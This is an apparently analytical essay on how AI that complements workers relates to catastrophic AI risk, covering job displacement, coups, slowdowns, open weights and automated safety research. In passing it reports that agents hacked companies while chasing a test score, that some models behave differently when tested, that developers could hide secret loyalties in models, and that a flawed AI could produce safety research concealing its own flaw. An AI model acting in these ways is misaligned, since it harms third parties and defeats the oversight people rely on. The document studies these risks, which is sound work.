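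In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone thinks job loss may be more like an extinction risk than it sounds, because people who are economically irrelevant might lose control of the resources they need to survive. Whittlestone recalls a 2023 US Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." People on Twitter mocked Blumenthal, and Whittlestone agrees that Altman meant extinction. But Whittlestone suspects that people worried about extreme risks neglect job loss because jobs seem to be outside their field and already get plenty of attention.

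A cashier's job matters as much as an official's if the aim is to protect incomes, but for keeping people in control, a few thousand positions in government, finance and infrastructure may matter more than millions of other jobs. Whittlestone suggests considering whether some of those positions should be off limits to AI. She also wants ideas, beyond a basic income, for societies in which power depends less on work.

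The likelihood of any of this is very uncertain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate of roughly a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within a century. The task models describe how this could happen, but they can't produce such estimates, which depend on guesses about how fast AI will improve and how much investment will follow.

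Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but few ways people notice and fight back. Jedlička expects people to organise, and thinks that the mere expectation of very advanced AI, as well as the AI itself, may cause some of the most serious disruption. English labourers noticed the threshing machines, but that wasn't enough to save their winter work. Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that a country which holds AI back may fall behind countries that don't.

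Job losses might also contribute to a catastrophe without being its main cause. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a "polycrisis" in which several harms, including unemployment, disinformation and easier access to weapons, make one another worse. A government dealing with mass unemployment might respond badly to a cyberattack, especially if disinformation had already destroyed public trust. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

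Researchers who study catastrophes have limited faith in steering AI towards complementing people as a remedy for the dangers of replacement. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the displacement of workers as a step towards a gradual loss of control. It concludes that governments can do little about the capabilities that cause the problem, because people want them, and should mostly manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues would tax income from AI and use some of it to subsidise human work in important sectors. But they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, since the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

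### Using AI to seize power

A small group could also use AI to take power suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways to do this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Somebody at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup.

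People who favor complementarity and people who work on AI safety both have reason to worry about secret loyalties, which are goals that a developer has deliberately hidden in a model. Defenders of complementarity want to keep people in positions where they can refuse orders. Safety researchers have methods that might expose a hidden goal, because it may look much like one that arose by accident in training.

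An AI system that reliably does what its operator wants is less likely to escape control, but also more useful to an operator who is planning a coup. Safety research that makes AI more obedient could therefore reduce one catastrophic risk and increase another. Developers can limit this danger by training models to refuse clearly illegal orders. However, anyone with full control of a model could try to remove that training, so people outside the chain of command would need to check which model the army was actually using.

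### Keeping people who can check the machines

Someone has to notice when AI goes wrong, but relying on AI can weaken the skills needed to do so. In a clinical study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22 percent of those they later performed without it. Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

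A profession also loses skill if it stops recruiting. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work they think AI will soon do, even before it can. If that happened in accounting, fewer people would be able to audit an AI accountant in twenty years. Hiring and training beginners would therefore help both workers and anyone who wants reliable human oversight. Some researchers think weaker skills could eventually make it harder to oversee AI in critical sectors, though Bengio and colleagues call such large-scale effects highly speculative.

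A human reviewer can be worth having even if they make the average result slightly worse. Suppose a chemical plant pays someone $100,000 a year to review an AI system's decisions. The reviewer spoils a few good decisions, which costs $20,000 a year, but has a 1 percent chance each year of preventing an accident that would do $500 million of damage. That protection is worth $5 million a year to society. But if the company that owns the plant is worth only $10 million, it can't lose more than that, so the protection is worth just $100,000 a year to the company. Because the reviewer costs it $120,000 a year in total, the company would save money by dismissing them.

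The reviewer's job exists only if the law makes the company pay for accidents, for instance through compulsory insurance, or requires a qualified person to approve dangerous decisions. Such rules would protect the public and create some skilled work, though probably not much, because one reviewer might oversee a plant that used to employ fifty operators.

### More time, but for what?

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking for ways to slow AI down. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures.

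The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. It doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. They might include ways for one country to verify that another has stopped training more powerful models.

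The letter doesn't mention jobs, but more time would help workers too. In July 2026 Acemoglu told Benjamin Guggenheim of the *Washington Post*'s policy newsletter that AI will probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade, according to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026). That is about 16 million jobs in the United States, or 1.6 million a year if the losses were spread evenly over ten years. If they happened over three years, it would be more than 5 million a year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has made a broader version of the argument, saying that companies may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden".

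The two groups may want to slow down different things, though. The letter is about developing more powerful AI, while people lose their jobs when employers adopt AI that already exists. If companies stopped improving their models, employers could keep replacing people with current ones for years. Bengio and colleagues mention pacing deployment, which would slow adoption directly. But someone worried about catastrophes might prefer companies to deploy today's models widely, so that people discover the models' faults before stronger models arrive.

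Slowing only deployment could even make matters worse. If developers kept improving AI while the law kept it out of workplaces, employers might adopt several years of progress at once when the law changed. Slowing only development avoids this problem but gives workers less immediate help. Hazra and colleagues doubt that slowing progress would work, since development may move to other countries. This is a strong objection to a slowdown in one country, and one reason the letter calls for an international effort.

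### Helping people do more includes helping criminals

Complementary AI is supposed to let people do things they couldn't do before, which can also help people who want to do harm. The same kind of assistant that lets a nurse do part of a doctor's job could let an amateur do part of a virologist's. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

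Making a rare skill common can greatly increase the danger even if almost everybody is harmless. Suppose 10,000 people know how to make a certain weapon and one person in a million would use it. On average, 0.01 of those 10,000 people would use it, so probably none would. If an AI assistant taught the skill to 10 million people, about ten of them would.

This is a serious conflict, but it affects relatively few kinds of work. Electricians, teachers and most nurses never need to know how to make a virus more infectious, so a model can refuse to help with that and remain just as useful to them. Developers can also remove some dangerous material from the training data. Computer security is harder, because defenders of a network need to find the same weaknesses as attackers. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software,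 and they are unsure whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

AI that replaces people can be just as useful to criminals. A fully automated hacking system would be more dangerous than an assistant that needed a skilled user, because a criminal could use it without skill or accomplices. So the danger of misuse is a reason to restrict certain capabilities, but not a good reason to prefer replacement to augmentation.

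### Should anyone be able to run the best models?

People disagree more sharply about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hazra and colleagues want AI researchers to focus on open models, because they expect workers to do better if a few large companies don't control AI. Carvalho pointed out that open models also make it harder for a supplier to cut customers off.

Spreading AI widely by releasing models' weights makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also makes dangerous uses harder to stop. A developer can't recall weights once it has released them. Users can remove the safeguards more easily than in a model that runs on the developer's computers, and they can use the model where nobody is monitoring them.

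AI companies disagreed about open weights in the summer of 2026. Willison describes an open letter that defended them as part of the tradition of open-source software. Anthropic didn't sign it and published its own position three days later. Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on companies that copy models on an industrial scale by training on their output, but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain commercially from a crackdown on copying. The warning may still be right, but governments have good reason to get advice from people who don't sell AI.

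One compromise is to release models openly after a delay. If open models were a year behind the best closed ones, an accounting firm could switch to them when its supplier charged too much, and safety researchers would have a year to look for dangerous uses before the models were released. This would stop working once year-old models could cause serious harm. After that, competition between several closely supervised suppliers might be the safest way to limit any one company's power, although it would do less for countries without AI companies of their own.

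### Should AI do the safety research?

Some safety researchers want to automate their own jobs. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build an AI system that could study how to keep more advanced AI under control. If AI speeds up the development of new models, an all-human safety team could fall further behind each year. If a team needs ten years to make a certain kind of AI safe and companies will build it in three, the team would have to work more than three times as fast, and AI might be the only way to do that.

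Automating safety research would put few jobs at stake compared with the whole labour market. Insisting that people do all of this research would be a poor way to protect workers if it made a serious accident more likely. The greater harm would be losing experts who can judge whether an AI's safety research is any good, because a flawed system might produce a convincing study that missed the system's own flaw.

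A second difficulty is that an AI system that can do safety research can probably do other AI research too, which is the kind of automation that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fear. Companies could use such a system to build more powerful models faster, leaving safety research no further ahead than before. A developer that automated safety work would have to devote enough computing power to it and keep enough people who could check the results.

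The example also shows why safety and complementarity are different properties. An accounting system could follow every instruction, protect its users' data and refuse every request for help with a weapon, and still make all accountants redundant. An assistant could raise electricians' pay but have a flaw that let attackers shut off the power. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 were dangerous even though they weren't taking over anybody's job. They were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, Axios reports.

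### Six measures compared

The two properties are separate, so a policy can improve one while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. Nobody has measured these effects, so the assessments below are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Measure | Likely effect on complementarity | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fund tools that assist nurses and teachers | Positive if the tools call for more skill and demand for the service grows | Little, unless the funding helps pay for much more powerful models |
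| Slow the development of the most powerful AI | Complementarity may last longer, but employers can still replace people with existing AI | Lower if developers use the time well and rivals slow down too |
| Release the most capable models openly | Mixed: cheaper assistants and less dependence on suppliers, but cheaper replacement too | Higher for misuse, though lower for one group monopolising AI |
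| Test models for dangerous capabilities before release | Almost none | Lower, but some models behave differently when tested |
| Require qualified people to approve critical decisions | Positive for a fairly small number of skilled workers | Lower if they keep their skills and can refuse |
| Automate safety research | Negative for some researchers | Lower if people can check the work, possibly higher if it speeds up all AI research |

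Requiring human approval is the only measure that clearly serves both aims. Openly releasing the most capable models and automating safety research involve the hardest choices. A government can both fund assistants and test for dangerous capabilities, because the two barely affect each other and compete mainly for money and officials' time.

Work on AI that complements people and work against catastrophes should not be treated as substitutes for each other. A country could spend heavily on tools for nurses and still suffer an AI-assisted pandemic. It could also let a few companies put most people out of work, even if its safety tests were excellent.

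### Does attention to one danger crowd out the other?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no evidence for the common criticism that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from harms that are already happening. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which most of them considered the greater concern anyway.

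This is good evidence that people can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because reading a headline takes a few seconds, whereas parliaments have to choose which bills to debate and foundations have to choose which projects to fund. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read the headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of news coverage.

The International AI Safety Report gives a small example of crowding out. When its editors narrowed it to the newest risks, they left bias and privacy to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. This was a reasonable way to divide the work, but a government that read only their report would learn less about those problems than it had the year before. The editors kept the coverage of labour markets, so attention to catastrophes does not always push out attention to jobs.

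### Using unemployment to win a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that concern about job losses could help prevent human extinction. They think humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research to survive, and that fear of extinction won't create enough support for it. Rapid job losses might create that support by bringing together unions, small businesses and workers in many countries. Sterri and Skjelbred prefer this approach to an earlier proposal to exploit AI accidents, because a serious accident might come too late or never.

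Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy depends on job losses being fast and painful. If AI replaced people slowly, many would find other work or blame themselves for not keeping up. They therefore suggest that campaigners might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a basic income. Once enough people were angry, the campaigners would help them demand a ban.

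Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this strategy is "ethically dubious", but argue that society normally allows firms to replace workers with machines, partly because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. This defence is weak here because the campaigners would be trying to ban advanced AI before it could deliver much of that benefit. Workers would lose their jobs without the usual compensation, for a plan that nobody had told them about. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the strategy might fail if it became public, and workers who found out would have good reason never to trust AI safety groups again.

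Making displacement worse in the hope of a ban could also backfire. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that mass unemployment could increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities, bring authoritarian governments to power and raise the risk of war. In Europe, workers who lost out to robots moved towards the radical right, whose members of parliament now mostly present AI as an opportunity. More displacement might therefore help elect governments that want to speed AI up.

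Unions and safety groups can still work together openly. A nurses' union may want a rule that a nurse must approve every change of treatment because it protects jobs, and a safety group may want the same rule because AI makes mistakes. They can campaign for it together without needing patients to be harmed or nurses to lose their jobs first.
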